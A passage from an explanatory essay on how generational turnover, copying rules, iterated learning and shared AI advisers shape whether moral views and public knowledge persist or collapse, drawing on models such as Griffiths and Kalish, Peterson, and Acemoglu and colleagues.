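Without explorers, no newcomer becomes a doubter. The 400 doubters die one by one, and the last is gone after about 330 years on average, compared with nearly 34,000 when newcomers copy a random resident. A 40 per cent minority also never wins under this rule, whereas it wins 40 per cent of the time under random copying. If people instead meet in small random groups and adopt each group's majority view, the minority's chance is tiny but not zero. *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* shows that this chance shrinks exponentially with population size. For 400 people out of 1,000,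 the formula gives a chance on the order of one in a billion.

Turnover is what locks this town in. The AI persuades only newcomers, so if nobody ever left, the split would stay at 60:40 forever.

Explorers help much less when newcomers copy the majority than when they copy at random. If a share *e* of newcomers choose by coin toss and the rest copy the majority, each newcomer joins the majority with probability 1 − *e*/2, because half the explorers land there by chance. The majority settles near that proportion of the population. If one newcomer in ten explores, affirmation passes 90 per cent after about 97 years and levels off at 95 per cent. With the same number of explorers and random copying, it would mostly stay between 40 and 60 per cent.

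For the AI to change its answer, the majority has to fall to half by chance. Each resident is a majority-holder with a probability of 1 − *e*/2, more or less independently, so this is like getting only 500 heads from 1,000 tosses of a coin that strongly favours heads. The chance at any one time is roughly proportional to

[*e*(2 − *e*)]^(*N*/2),

which falls exponentially as the population grows.

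| Share of newcomers who explore | Where the majority settles | Average wait until the town is evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 95 per cent | more than 10³⁶⁰ years |
| 50 per cent | 75 per cent | about 10⁶³ years |
| 90 per cent | 55 per cent | about 7,000 years |

In a group of 20 people where half of newcomers explore, the average wait for the majority to change is about 23 complete turnovers. In the town, it is more than 10⁶¹ turnovers. A large population has no absorbing state here, and dissenters are common, but the majority is effectively permanent.

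The AI has this effect because it counts everyone. *Phase transition of the 3-majority opinion dynamics with noisy interactions* (2021) models people who follow the majority of three others. A stable majority survives only if noise replaces less than a third of the opinions they hear. *Phase transitions in the majority-vote model with two types of noises* (2015) also puts the threshold at one third when the noise comes from people who sometimes choose at random. By the same reasoning, the threshold is higher for larger samples. If newcomers consulted 11 residents, about 63 per cent of newcomers would have to explore before the majority dissolved. The figure rises to about 88 per cent if they consulted 101, and close to 100 per cent with an AI that counts the whole town.

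An AI that gave each answer as often as residents hold it would have no such effect. With 600 affirmers and 400 doubters, it would present the duty to six newcomers in ten and argue against it to the other four. This would be like each newcomer copying a random resident, and two explorers per turnover would again be enough to keep the town from near-unanimity in the very long run. So how an AI turns a spread of opinion into an answer can matter more than how many people explore.

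Economists found a similar gap between what must happen eventually and what happens within a lifetime. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added continual random changes of behaviour to coordination games, in which people do best by choosing what others choose. These changes drastically reduced the number of outcomes that could last in the long run, even where several could have lasted without them. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how fast populations reach those outcomes. He found that history largely determines what people do over any finite period in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, but not necessarily where people deal with only a few neighbours. A shared AI that reports the overall majority removes this advantage of small neighbourhoods, because every newcomer learns what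 the whole population does.

### Replacing the users of a trusted AI

Qiu and colleagues do not include turnover in their trust model, but their equations show whether deaths would reduce the confidence that builds up in it.

In each round, users in the model combine their own observations with the AI's latest report, without carrying over their overall conclusion from the previous round. A user who leaves therefore takes away only their own observations and anything they haven't yet reported to the AI.

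In the earlier example of 100 users and one AI, with both trusts at 0.2, confidence quadruples on each trip around the loop. If one user leaves after round 20, the newcomer who replaces them makes a single observation, hears the AI's report, and is immediately as confident as if they had made about 2.5 million observations. A user who has been there for all 21 rounds has the equivalent of only 20 more observations.

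Turnover also hardly moves the threshold, because it can break the loop only when someone leaves after hearing from the AI and before reporting back. If 2 per cent of users leave at that point in every round, confidence multiplies by 3.92 per round instead of 4. More than 75 per cent would have to leave at that point to bring the factor below 1.

Below the threshold, turnover does some harm. Users in a closed population accumulate observations without limit, but in an open one each departure removes some, so the users' total stops growing. Beliefs still converge to the truth, but only because the AI in this model makes its own observations and never leaves. If the AI learned only from its users, its errors would stay about the same size forever.

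Lower trust can bring the loop below the threshold. To allow for unequal trust, Qiu and colleagues multiply each user's trust in the AI by the AI's trust in that user, then add up the results. Each of the 100 users contributes 0.04, for a total of 4, and a user who ignores the AI contributes nothing. The sum falls below 1 only if more than 75 of the 100 ignore it. If half of all newcomers ignored the AI and the rest trusted it as before, the sum would level off at 2 and the loop would keep amplifying. Trusting the AI less, without ignoring it, would also work, but every user's trust would have to fall from 0.2 to less than 0.05.

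Even if every newcomer ignored the AI from now on, the effect would be slow. Suppose they do, while residents go on trusting it and 2 per cent of users are new each year. The sum reaches 1 after about 69 years. Until then, the confidence the group has inherited from the past keeps growing, though ever more slowly. It then takes about another 69 years for that confidence to shrink back to its present level, however often the developer retrains the AI. After that, new observations can soon outweigh it. In this model, the false belief is thus permanent only as long as enough people trust the AI, and turnover can end it if newcomers trust the AI less than the people they replace.

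Replacing the AI alone would not help much. The AI rebuilds its belief in each round from its own observations and its users' reports, so a new version that learned from the same users would soon regain the old confidence. That confidence survives as long as either the users or the AI can pass it back to the other. Because people die one at a time, the AI is always there to pass the remaining users' conclusions on to each newcomer.

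### When the memory belongs to one person

A personal AI is different because its memory holds only one user's values. If a user in the model of Tomašev and colleagues dies and the newcomer gets a new AI, the old AI's record of the dead user's values stops influencing anyone. The new AI starts from the newcomer's own values, so at first it doesn't shift them.

How much a fresh start helps depends on how far back the AI's record goes. At the default setting, the AI replaces a tenth of its record at each step, so a value the user held 44 steps ago has less than 1 per cent of its original weight. Death erases a few dozen steps of history, which is very little if a step is a day or a week. If the AI replaced only a thousandth of its record at each step, the record would reach back thousands of steps, and the users' steady lag behind the environment would rise from 40 to 2,020 steps' worth of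 drift. A fresh start would then help much more.

The newcomer can still pick up old values from neighbours, whose own AIs have been slowing their change. The developer also has to give a new AI a starting estimate of its user's values. If that estimate is the average across existing users, the personal AI starts out like a shared one, and its first advice to the newcomer reflects that average.

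## What survives when every founder has been replaced

So far, newcomers have either copied a view exactly or ignored it. But a child in the town can't see what her elders believe. She works out what they probably think from what they do, and fills the gaps with her own leanings. Researchers call it iterated learning when each person learns this way from someone who learned the same way. The simplest case is a transmission chain, in which each learner learns only from the one before, so the third learner never meets the founder.

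### A chain that forgets where it started

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up. They were studying languages, but their mathematics applies to any set of options. Every learner starts with the same prior, which is a probability for each option before seeing any evidence. The learner observes the previous person's behaviour and updates the prior by Bayes' rule, multiplying each option's prior probability by the probability of that behaviour under the option, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The learner then adopts one option by sampling, which means choosing at random with the updated probabilities.

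Suppose the town's newcomers lean slightly towards the duty to take in a frail parent, with a prior of 0.6 for affirming it. Each newcomer observes one elder make one decision about a parent, and elders act on their real view 90 per cent of the time. Of 100 elders, a newcomer would expect 60 to affirm the duty, 54 of whom would act on it, and 40 to deny it, 4 of whom would take a parent in anyway. If she sees an elder take a parent in, the chance that the elder affirms the duty is 54 in 58, or 93 per cent. If she sees an elder refuse, the chance is 6 in 42, or 14 per cent.

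Allowing for elders who act against their own view, a newcomer who learns from an affirmer becomes an affirmer 85 per cent of the time. One who learns from a denier does so 22 per cent of the time. The elder's view therefore makes a difference of 63 percentage points, and each later generation keeps only 63 per cent of the difference that reached it. The chance that the learner in generation *n* affirms the duty is

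0.6 + 0.63ⁿ × (*x*₀ − 0.6),

where *x*₀ is 1 if the founder affirmed it and 0 if the founder denied it.

| Generation | Chance of affirming if the founder affirmed | Chance of affirming if the founder denied | Founder's remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 per cent | 22 per cent | 63 points |
| 2 | 76 per cent | 36 per cent | 40 points |
| 5 | 64 per cent | 54 per cent | 10 points |
| 10 | 60 per cent | 59 per cent | 1 point |

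Both columns approach 60 per cent, the prior. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens with any number of options and any amount of evidence, as long as the chain can eventually get from every option to every other. It happens because every learner brings in the prior again, while the founder's view enters only once. Once 60 per cent of elders affirm the duty, the newcomers' prior matches the share among their elders, so sampling gives 60 per cent again.

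A single chain never settles on one view. In the example, it affirms the duty for about seven generations at a time and denies it for four or five. In a large town where each newcomer learns from one elder, the share of affirmers settles at 60 per cent, so neither view locks in. (With two options, this learning rule is equivalent to copying the elder 63 per cent of the time and otherwise tossing a coin weighted 60:40.) But if the prior were 95 per cent, 95 per cent of the town would end up affirming the duty whatever the founders had thought, and only a change in newcomers' leanings would alter that share. Even with every founder replaced, the town would be locked in, by newcomers' bias rather than by historical accident.

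That bias need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as everything that makes an option easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and what a learner already knows from elsewhere, so the founders may have influenced it. For example, if they built houses with a spare room for a grandparent, newcomers might find the duty easier to accept long after the founders' own opinions had stopped having any effect. The theorem leaves out this kind of influence because it holds the prior fixed.

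### Better teaching means slower forgetting

By the theorem, the chain ends in the same place however much evidence each learner sees, but the amount of evidence strongly affects how long it takes to get there. The table shows the same rule applied to newcomers who see one elder make several separate decisions.

| Decisions observed | Influence kept per generation | Generations until 1 per cent is left |
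|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 per cent | 10 |
| 3 | 90 per cent | 42 |
| 10 | 99.8 per cent | about 2,200 |

Ten human generations take nearly three centuries, and 2,200 take about 60,000 years. If elders always acted on their real view, a newcomer could copy it perfectly from one observation, and the founder's view would last forever. A chain of well-taught newcomers can therefore be locked in for all practical purposes, even though the theorem implies that the founder's view must eventually be lost.

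The prior influences beliefs repeatedly because information is lost between one person and the next. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, discuss an ideal chain in which nothing is lost. Each learner passes on its complete belief, including its degree of certainty, and the next learner starts from there. Such a chain behaves like a single learner who has seen all the evidence, so replacing its members makes no difference.

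Prystawski and colleagues limited how much information each learner in a chain could pass to the next, with each learner also making one observation of the world. When learners could pass on less than about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first because they inherited misleading beliefs. With somewhat more, accuracy often improved for a while and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, the chain learned almost as well as if communication had been perfect. Good communication let knowledge build up because the learners were estimating something they could observe, but where nobody can observe the right answer, it preserves whatever the founders thought.

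### Decisive learners and several teachers

Instead of sampling, a newcomer might adopt whichever view seems more likely. In the example, a single observation always outweighs a 60:40 prior, so she would adopt the view that the elder's action suggests and be wrong one time in ten. The prior then has no effect. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas give a long-run split of 50:50, and the founder's influence falls to 80 per cent of its previous level with each generation, reaching 1 per cent after about 21 generations.

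The prior has a large effect when evidence is often missing. Suppose half of all newcomers learn from an elder whose parents died young, so the elder never faced the decision. Those newcomers have only their prior leaning to go on, and since they choose the likelier view, all of them affirm the duty. In the long run, 92 per cent of the population affirms it. Any prior between 50 and 90 per cent would give the same result, so a barely noticeable leaning could produce a large majority. Samplers with the same gaps in their evidence would still end at 60 per cent.

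The founders' views can again affect the long-run outcome when each newcomer learns from several people. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) simulates newcomers who each sample a view, as in the original theorem, but see three actions by people picked at random from the previous generation. The population is infinite, the prior is again 0.6, and actions match views 95 per cent of the time. If more than about 44.65 per cent of the founders affirm the duty, affirmers end up at 98 per cent of the population. If fewer do, Smith's equation gives a final share of about 3 per cent.

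This happens because newcomers treat a mixed sample as noisy evidence of a single view. If two of three elders take their parents in, and each action is 95 per cent reliable, the evidence favours the duty by 19 to 1. So a modest majority among elders becomes a larger one among newcomers, and the next generation sees a more lopsided sample. A difference of one percentage point in the founders' opinions can still determine what nearly everyone thinks long after the founders have died.

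The result depends on newcomers assuming that there is one view to find. In *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers*, Burkett and Griffiths (2010) let learners acquire several languages at once. When the learners expected strongly enough that their teachers spoke different languages, the prior regained the influence it has in a simple chain. A child who expects elders to disagree would take a two-to-one split among them as a sign that they hold different views, rather than as mixed evidence about a single view. But it is easier to speak two languages than to both accept and reject a duty, so expecting disagreement may not restore the prior's influence as fully for values.

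### An AI between the generations

An AI that learns from elders and teaches newcomers is an extra learner in the chain, with its own prior. Suppose the AI observes one elder's decision and samples a view by the rule above, and a newcomer then learns from one answer by the AI that is as reliable as the elder's decision. If people still have a prior of 60 per cent for the duty but the AI's prior is 30 per cent, the share of affirmers among people settles at 48 per cent, turning a majority for the duty into a minority. The founders' influence also fades faster, because information is now lost twice in each human generation. It falls to 1 per cent after about five generations, compared with ten without the AI.

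If the AI's prior for the duty were 5 per cent, people would settle at 29 per cent. The long-run share is a weighted average of the two priors, and the AI's weight rises from 41 per cent in the first case to 56 per cent in the second. Learners with more extreme priors have more weight because evidence moves them less. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, similarly found in four sets of simulations and an experiment with people that learners with the strongest biases have a disproportionate effect on the outcome when biases differ. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, still lists the effect of mixed biases as an open question.

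Developers could also chain several AI systems, each learning from the one before. At the pace of recent releases, at least 22 model lifetimes fit into one human generation. If each version learned from a single answer by the previous version, almost none of the elders' influence would survive, and people would settle at 41 per cent. If each learned from ten answers, about 95 per cent of that influence would survive all 22 steps. Real models train on far more than ten answers, so small samples are unlikely to erase the elders' views. A developer's own choices about training could erase them much faster.

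Not every language model behaves like a learner who samples. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told several models released in 2024 how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked how many heads to expect in 100. They then simulated ten new tosses at the predicted rate and asked again, repeating this to form a chain. GPT-4o-mini mostly scaled up the number it was given, so its chains ended at all heads or all tails, with odds that depended on the starting number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around half heads wherever they began, and GPT-4o's ended close to all heads. An AI in the chain may therefore preserve a historical accident or pull the chain toward its own bias. The same model can also behave differently on different tasks, since the starting point made no difference for any model when Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy.

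An AI's leanings may also resemble people's. According to the review in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), people who retell stories tend to keep negative details better than positive ones, and stereotypical details better than others. Language models that summarize the same material show many of the same preferences. At every handover, such an AI would push in the direction people already lean.

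The closest real test of complete replacement among AI systems comes from research on model collapse, the decline in quality when language models train on their own output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) ran chains of ten generations with two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original base model trained on them. Every learner was therefore a newcomer with the same starting biases, and only the text passed from one generation to the next.

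Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In chains that began with ordinary text, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In chains that began with artificially regular text, it started at 0.52, peaked at 0.54 and fell to 0.33. The final scores were close despite the different starting texts, as expected if newcomers' shared biases outweigh the founding text. Training first improved the language's structure by making it more regular, but then made it so regular that some of that structure was lost.

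The structure lasted when, between generations, the researchers kept only the 70 per cent of passages that a larger model scored highest on tests of whether they communicated their content. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not have this effect. The tests gave the chain an outside standard, much like the moving environment in Tomašev and colleagues' model. Such a standard is fairly easy to state for the usefulness of a passage, but whoever designs a filter for values would have to decide which values deserve to continue. The experiment is about language, though, and its models were given no new human text after the start, whereas most developers would include some.

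### Replacing people in the laboratory

In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group could keep an arbitrary belief while its members changed. Their study, *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*, used an illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to drift in a dark room. People judging alone say it moves about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell placed newcomers among accomplices who claimed it moved about 15, and the newcomers gave exaggerated estimates too. The experimenters replaced the accomplices one at a time with new participants, then replaced those participants in turn.

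The exaggeration persisted for several replacements after the last accomplice left, so people who had never met an accomplice were passing it on. But it shrank with each newcomer until estimates of the light's movement were back to normal. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition if newcomers keep nudging it in a natural direction, and that beliefs which do persist must have some value of their own. The second conclusion goes too far. The light never moved, so the right answer was zero. Turnover removed the accomplices' error but returned the groups to an error that everybody shared, as one would expect from the convergence theorem.

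Ten years later, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan followed up with *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture*, in which they gave groups one of two workable strategies for a shared task. Newcomers kept the easier strategy for generations but soon dropped the more complicated one. An arbitrary tradition can evidently last if newcomers have no reason to prefer something else.

Neither experiment tested replacement against keeping the same people, but researchers on the origins of language have made that comparison. *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013) simulates pairs of speakers who start with a language that has a separate, arbitrary word for each of four meanings. Each pair learns the language from 20 examples and then talks for 40 rounds. In the closed version, the same pair then learns again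 from its own words, while in the chains a new pair learns from 20 examples of what the previous pair said.

The closed pairs kept the arbitrary language. Smith and colleagues describe it as "locked in" because the speakers continually gave each other new evidence for it, even though they remembered only their latest 80 examples. In the chains, the languages became systematic. Each part of a word stood for one part of the meaning, so a newcomer could work out words they had never heard. But if the speakers had no need to avoid ambiguity, the chains drifted towards using one word for everything. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) also compared closed pairs and chains, this time with human participants, and systematic structure again emerged in the chains.

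This is direct evidence that a closed population can keep an arbitrary convention that an open one would lose. But turnover removed whatever was hard to learn, and only the need to communicate kept the result useful. A moral rule with careful exceptions, such as a duty to parents that lapses if they were cruel, might be similarly hard to pass on, and newcomers could lose the exceptions without anyone having rejected them.

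A group can keep what its members have worked out even as they are replaced. Derex and colleagues had 570 people play a game in which players combine simple items into tools and tools into virtual totem poles. Some played alone, 212 played in 53 chains of four, and others played in fixed groups of two or four. Each person in a chain played one 25-minute session and inherited the previous player's written record of discoveries. The record contained only recipes, so newcomers had to rebuild any tools they wanted to use. Scores in the chains still rose from one generation to the next. Among the fixed groups, larger ones scored higher.

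Fixed groups can improve because their members get more practice. Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* that this makes it hard to tell what newcomers could learn from them, whereas replacing people tests it directly. Derex and colleagues also had 59 people play alone on four separate days, each time inheriting their own record, to compare them with chains whose members inherited someone else's. In all these versions, players could tell from the game's score when they had made progress, but the town has no such score for its views on parents.

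### From a warning to a rule

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, come closest to studying values in a chain. The first participants read about an imaginary people called Glerks, for whom some activity is dangerous. In one scenario, purple berries are poisonous to them. Each participant wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and someone in the next generation learned about the Glerks only from that message. Each of the five scenarios ran for four generations of 90 participants.

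Over the generations, messages increasingly contained the instruction without the reason. "Don't eat the purple berries" is shorter than an explanation and serves the same purpose, and a parent who never heard the reason can't pass it on. Readers of a bare instruction tended to infer a rule. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that the activity was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Agreement that it was unsafe fell slightly but stayed high.

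In this case, turnover produced a rule that the founders did not have. The original text contained only a fact about danger, and no participant set out to make a rule. Similarly, the town's elders might tell their children that a frail grandmother could fall if she lives alone, and their great-grandchildren might know only that a decent family never lets her live alone. If the town later built safe housing for the elderly, the fact would no longer apply, but the rule might survive because nobody remembered the reason for it.

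The effect is moderate, less than one point on the scale over the whole chain. It is also an effect on participants' beliefs about an imaginary people's rules. Someone can be confident that Glerks forbid purple berries without caring whether Glerks eat them, so the study shows how people come to believe that a rule exists, which is only part of coming to hold a value.

### Short generations and long childhoods

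A laboratory can run four generations in an afternoon, which would take a society more than a century. Experimenters can also give many chains the same starting point and decide who learns from whom, which nobody can do with a society. If the same change appears in chain after chain, as it did with the warnings, the handover itself is probably causing it. The speed of the change is much less informative, because a participant may see one short message or a few dozen examples, while a child watches her parents for years. In the worked example, increasing the number of observations from one to ten lengthened the time to forget the founders from 10 generations to about 2,200. Laboratory chains are therefore likely to forget much faster than families do. Derex and colleagues make a related point about knowledge, that experiments can't test what a person could achieve in a lifetime because sessions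 are so much shorter.

Upbringing can also involve penalties for dissent, which these experiments mostly leave out. Participants in Jacobs and Campbell's dark room did not risk losing a friend or an inheritance by saying 4 inches. A family that punishes dissent may keep an arbitrary value going long after newcomers have privately stopped believing in it, and later newcomers who see only obedience would take it as evidence of belief.

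The participants were already used to judging distances when they entered the dark room, and they came from a population that the accomplices had never influenced. Each replacement therefore brought in a fresh sample of ordinary judgement from outside, as in Hendrickx and Martin's model. A society in which everyone held the exaggerated belief would have no such outsiders, though its children could still look at the light for themselves.

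## Newcomers who learn mainly from AI

In the dark room, every newcomer looked at the light before giving an estimate. If newcomers had instead asked an AI that learned from their predecessors' answers, they would have had no judgement of their own to add. In several recent models, newcomers learn mainly from AI. In one of them, a loss of knowledge that would otherwise stay limited grows because of turnover.

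### Taking a narrow picture for the whole

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (later published in *AI & Society*, 2025), ran the same model with and without generations. The model represents all knowledge of a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. If the subject were how families care for frail parents, a parent moving in with a daughter would be near the middle, and a village custom of neighbours taking turns would be far out in a tail.

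In each round, 25 learners each choose whether to take a sample from the whole curve, take a sample from an AI with less effort, or learn nothing. A full sample is like searching an archive or reading a whole book, and an AI sample is like reading a short summary. By default, the AI's samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than 40 per cent of what there is to know.

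The latest 100 samples of both kinds form the public picture of the subject. Learners are rewarded more when their sample moves this picture closer to the truth, so neglected knowledge becomes valuable. They also see how well each kind of sample was rewarded in the previous round and adjust their choices. If they adjust quickly, they can largely offset the temptation to use AI samples because they are easier to get.

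The generational rule weakens this correction. At regular intervals a new generation arrives, treats the public picture as the whole curve, and samples only within its width. The AI's cut-off points move inwards to match. Even newcomers who choose full samples therefore search only the range covered by the public picture they inherited.

In a simplified calculation where half of all samples always come from the AI, the public picture is about 77 per cent as wide as the truth. In a closed population it stays at 77 per cent, because the other half of the samples still come from the whole curve. When there are generations, each group of newcomers starts from the narrower curve and narrows it again by the same proportion. The picture falls to 59 per cent of its original width after two generations and 9 per cent after nine.

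Peterson's learners can change how often they use AI, and his results are less extreme. He measures the gap between the public picture and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap. The table gives his results after nine generations. For scale, the last column converts each distance into the width of a bell curve that lies that far from a wider one with the same centre.

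| Price of an AI sample | Distance from the truth | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 | 83 per cent |
| 20 per cent cheaper | 0.22 | 64 per cent |
| 50 per cent cheaper | 0.40 | 41 per cent |

Peterson found that without generations, the public picture loses at most part of its tails and then stays stable, but with generations the errors compound. He tried new generations every 3, 5, 10 and 20 rounds and found that the interval made little difference. This is surprising, since a run of 100 rounds has about 33 handovers at the shortest interval and no more than five at the longest. It may be partly because the public picture covers the latest 100 samples, so after three rounds it still includes many from the previous generation and has had less time to narrow. In this model, slower turnover would give little protection against the damage done by newcomers who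 mistake the public picture for the whole.

That makes the generational rule the most important assumption, and it is a strong one. Peterson defends it by suggesting that newcomers may think their predecessors would have explored anything worthwhile outside the range they passed on. His example is Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BCE that the earth goes round the sun. Later astronomers might have reconsidered the idea sooner if earlier generations had not neglected his works. But newcomers can also discover something outside the inherited range by chance, which the rule does not allow. Peterson adds that a "generation" could instead be one step in a chain of AI systems that learn from each other's output. The same narrowing could then happen quickly, without any turnover in the human population.

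Peterson's model is about knowledge, but he also tested how AI answers a question about values. He asked four language models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, what human well-being depends on according to philosophers. Across all versions of the question, the answers mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali 62 times. Asking for "diverse" philosophers did not make the answers much more even. Asking about a particular region, such as the Islamic world, raised their evenness from 0.55 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means that every philosopher or tradition appears equally often. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may answer differently. But the result fits the generational rule well, because the models could describe rarer traditions to users who knew to ask about them, and a newcomer who has never heard of a tradition is unlikely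 to ask.

The narrowing could be stronger or weaker for values than in the simulation. Peterson's learners benefit from recovering neglected knowledge, whereas someone who revives an unpopular moral view may lose friends over it. But a newcomer may come to doubt a moral rule through experience, such as looking after a difficult parent, without needing an archive.

### A stock of knowledge that each cohort must renew

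*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models complete turnover. Everyone lives for one period, and each cohort inherits only what earlier cohorts made public.

People in the model need both general knowledge and knowledge specific to their own situation. A woman in the town whose father has dementia, for example, needs to know how dementia progresses and what her father can still do for himself. She learns something about both by looking into his case. She does this for his sake, but it also adds a little to what the town knows about dementia. The AI advises her about her father but, in the basic model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

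The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is a precision, the reciprocal of the variance of the public's best estimate. If a cohort adds *A* to it, the next cohort inherits *X*ₜ₊₁, where

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *A*ₜ) + *d*.

The last term, *d*, is the uncertainty added as the world changes, for example when new diseases or treatments appear. Suppose *d* is 0.1 and the stock is 5. If the cohort adds 5, the stock rises to 10, which corresponds to a variance of 0.1. The changing world then adds 0.1, so the next cohort inherits a variance of 0.2, or a stock of 5 again. If every cohort added only 0.5, the stock would settle at 2. A small but steady contribution therefore can't lead to collapse, which requires people to contribute less and less as the stock shrinks.

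They do so because general and specific knowledge are more useful together. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that if the woman misunderstands dementia, knowing exactly what her father can do is of no use to her. The less general knowledge the town has, the less she gains by studying his case.

Accurate AI advice also lowers a newcomer's effort. In the model, a person with a precision of 1 about their own case has a 68 per cent chance of judging it well enough. One more unit of precision raises that to 84 per cent. If an AI has already raised the precision to 4, the chance is 95 per cent, and one more unit adds only 2 percentage points. The same effort then improves her chance much less, so she sensibly makes less effort. She is better off, but later cohorts inherit less general knowledge.

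Whether this can end in collapse depends on how fast effort falls when it is less rewarding. In the model, the cost of effort is proportional to effort raised to a power *c*, which is greater than 1. When the stock is already small, maintaining a stock one tenth the size takes about one hundredth of the effort. What people actually do is proportional to the stock raised to the power 1/(2(*c* − 1)):

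| Effort-cost exponent (*c*) | Effort left after the stock falls to a tenth | Effort needed | What happens to a very small stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/10 | 1/100 | It grows |
| 1.25 | 1/100 | 1/100 | Borderline |
| 1.2 | 1/316 | 1/100 | It shrinks towards zero |

Collapse is therefore a stable outcome only if the exponent is below 1.25. At exactly 1.25, doubling one's effort makes it about 2.4 times as burdensome, and a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4 per cent. Above 1.25, better AI lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge, but some remains as long as the AI's accuracy is finite.

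Below 1.25, if the AI's accuracy is under a critical level, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough and loses it otherwise. More accurate AI raises the amount needed. Above the critical level, general knowledge declines toward zero in every society, and the fall can be sudden because the high-knowledge outcome no longer exists. Acemoglu and colleagues propose withholding AI advice for a time to rebuild general knowledge, then limiting the AI's accuracy. That works only if general knowledge is still above the minimum that applies without AI. Below that minimum, it keeps shrinking even after the AI is gone. This would be lock-in by the definition used for values, because the state outlasts its cause.

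The equation no longer has an endpoint at zero if some source adds to the stock of knowledge in every period, however little effort people make. In the numerical example, adding 0.5 per period keeps the stock from settling below 2. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind AI systems that generate knowledge themselves. They point to games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs, where AI already produces new results that a rule or a proof checker can confirm. A fixed minimum of compulsory study would have the same effect in the equation. More accurate AI advice still lowers the stock, and a society can still end up with much less knowledge than it could have had. Similarly, in the copying models, even a few independent explorers removed the absorbing state.

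Turnover does not cause the collapse in this model, although every cohort dies after one period. Each person faces a new specific problem every period, all general knowledge is public, and nobody contributes enough to affect their own future, so people who lived forever would face the same choice each period and make the same effort. The stock of general knowledge shrinks because the world changes, which would also happen in a closed population. Turnover would matter if people held general knowledge privately and it died with them, but the model has no older people to hold or pass on such knowledge.

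The size of the effect in real life is unknown. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimated how sharply people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. The best evidence it discusses comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats, and some may have spent the time saved on harder problems that also add to public knowledge.

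The result carries over to values only loosely. At the zero endpoint nobody has any useful general knowledge, which is different from everyone sharing one view. The model's AI also gives honest advice about individual cases and does not favour any opinion. The town's stock of arguments might be a closer parallel to general knowledge in the model. Families who talk about a difficult decision over a parent give their neighbours reasons to consider. If an AI settled each case in private, newcomers might inherit the town's conclusion about the duty with fewer of the reasons for and against it. That seems plausible, but the model does not show it.

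### Better copies and fewer surprises

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 model of how skills improve over generations. In each generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but their results vary, and in a large population a few lucky or inventive learners do better than the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of them.

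If *a* is the typical shortfall and *b* measures how much results vary, the best skill among *N* learners rises in each generation by an average of

*b* (ln *N* + 0.58) − *a*.

Progress therefore depends on variation as well as accuracy. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the shortfall and the variation. They distinguish people who take suggestions from AI but do most of the work themselves from people who let AI do most of the work. In one comparison, taking suggestions cuts the shortfall by 20 per cent and the variation by 5 per cent, while handing over the work cuts both by half. The table applies these reductions to 1,000 learners with a shortfall of 5 and a variation of 1.

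| Use of AI | Average learner's gap to the person they copy | Rise in the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| For suggestions | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| To do most of the work | 2.2 | 1.2 |

People who hand over the work to AI start closest to the best performer, but the best performer then improves at half the speed. In the simulations, a tenth of the population uses AI at first, and its use spreads as people imitate those with higher skills. Populations that hand over the work lead at first, but those that take suggestions from AI overtake them after 18 generations. The table also shows that skills improve faster with AI than without it if AI makes copying much more accurate and reduces variation only slightly.

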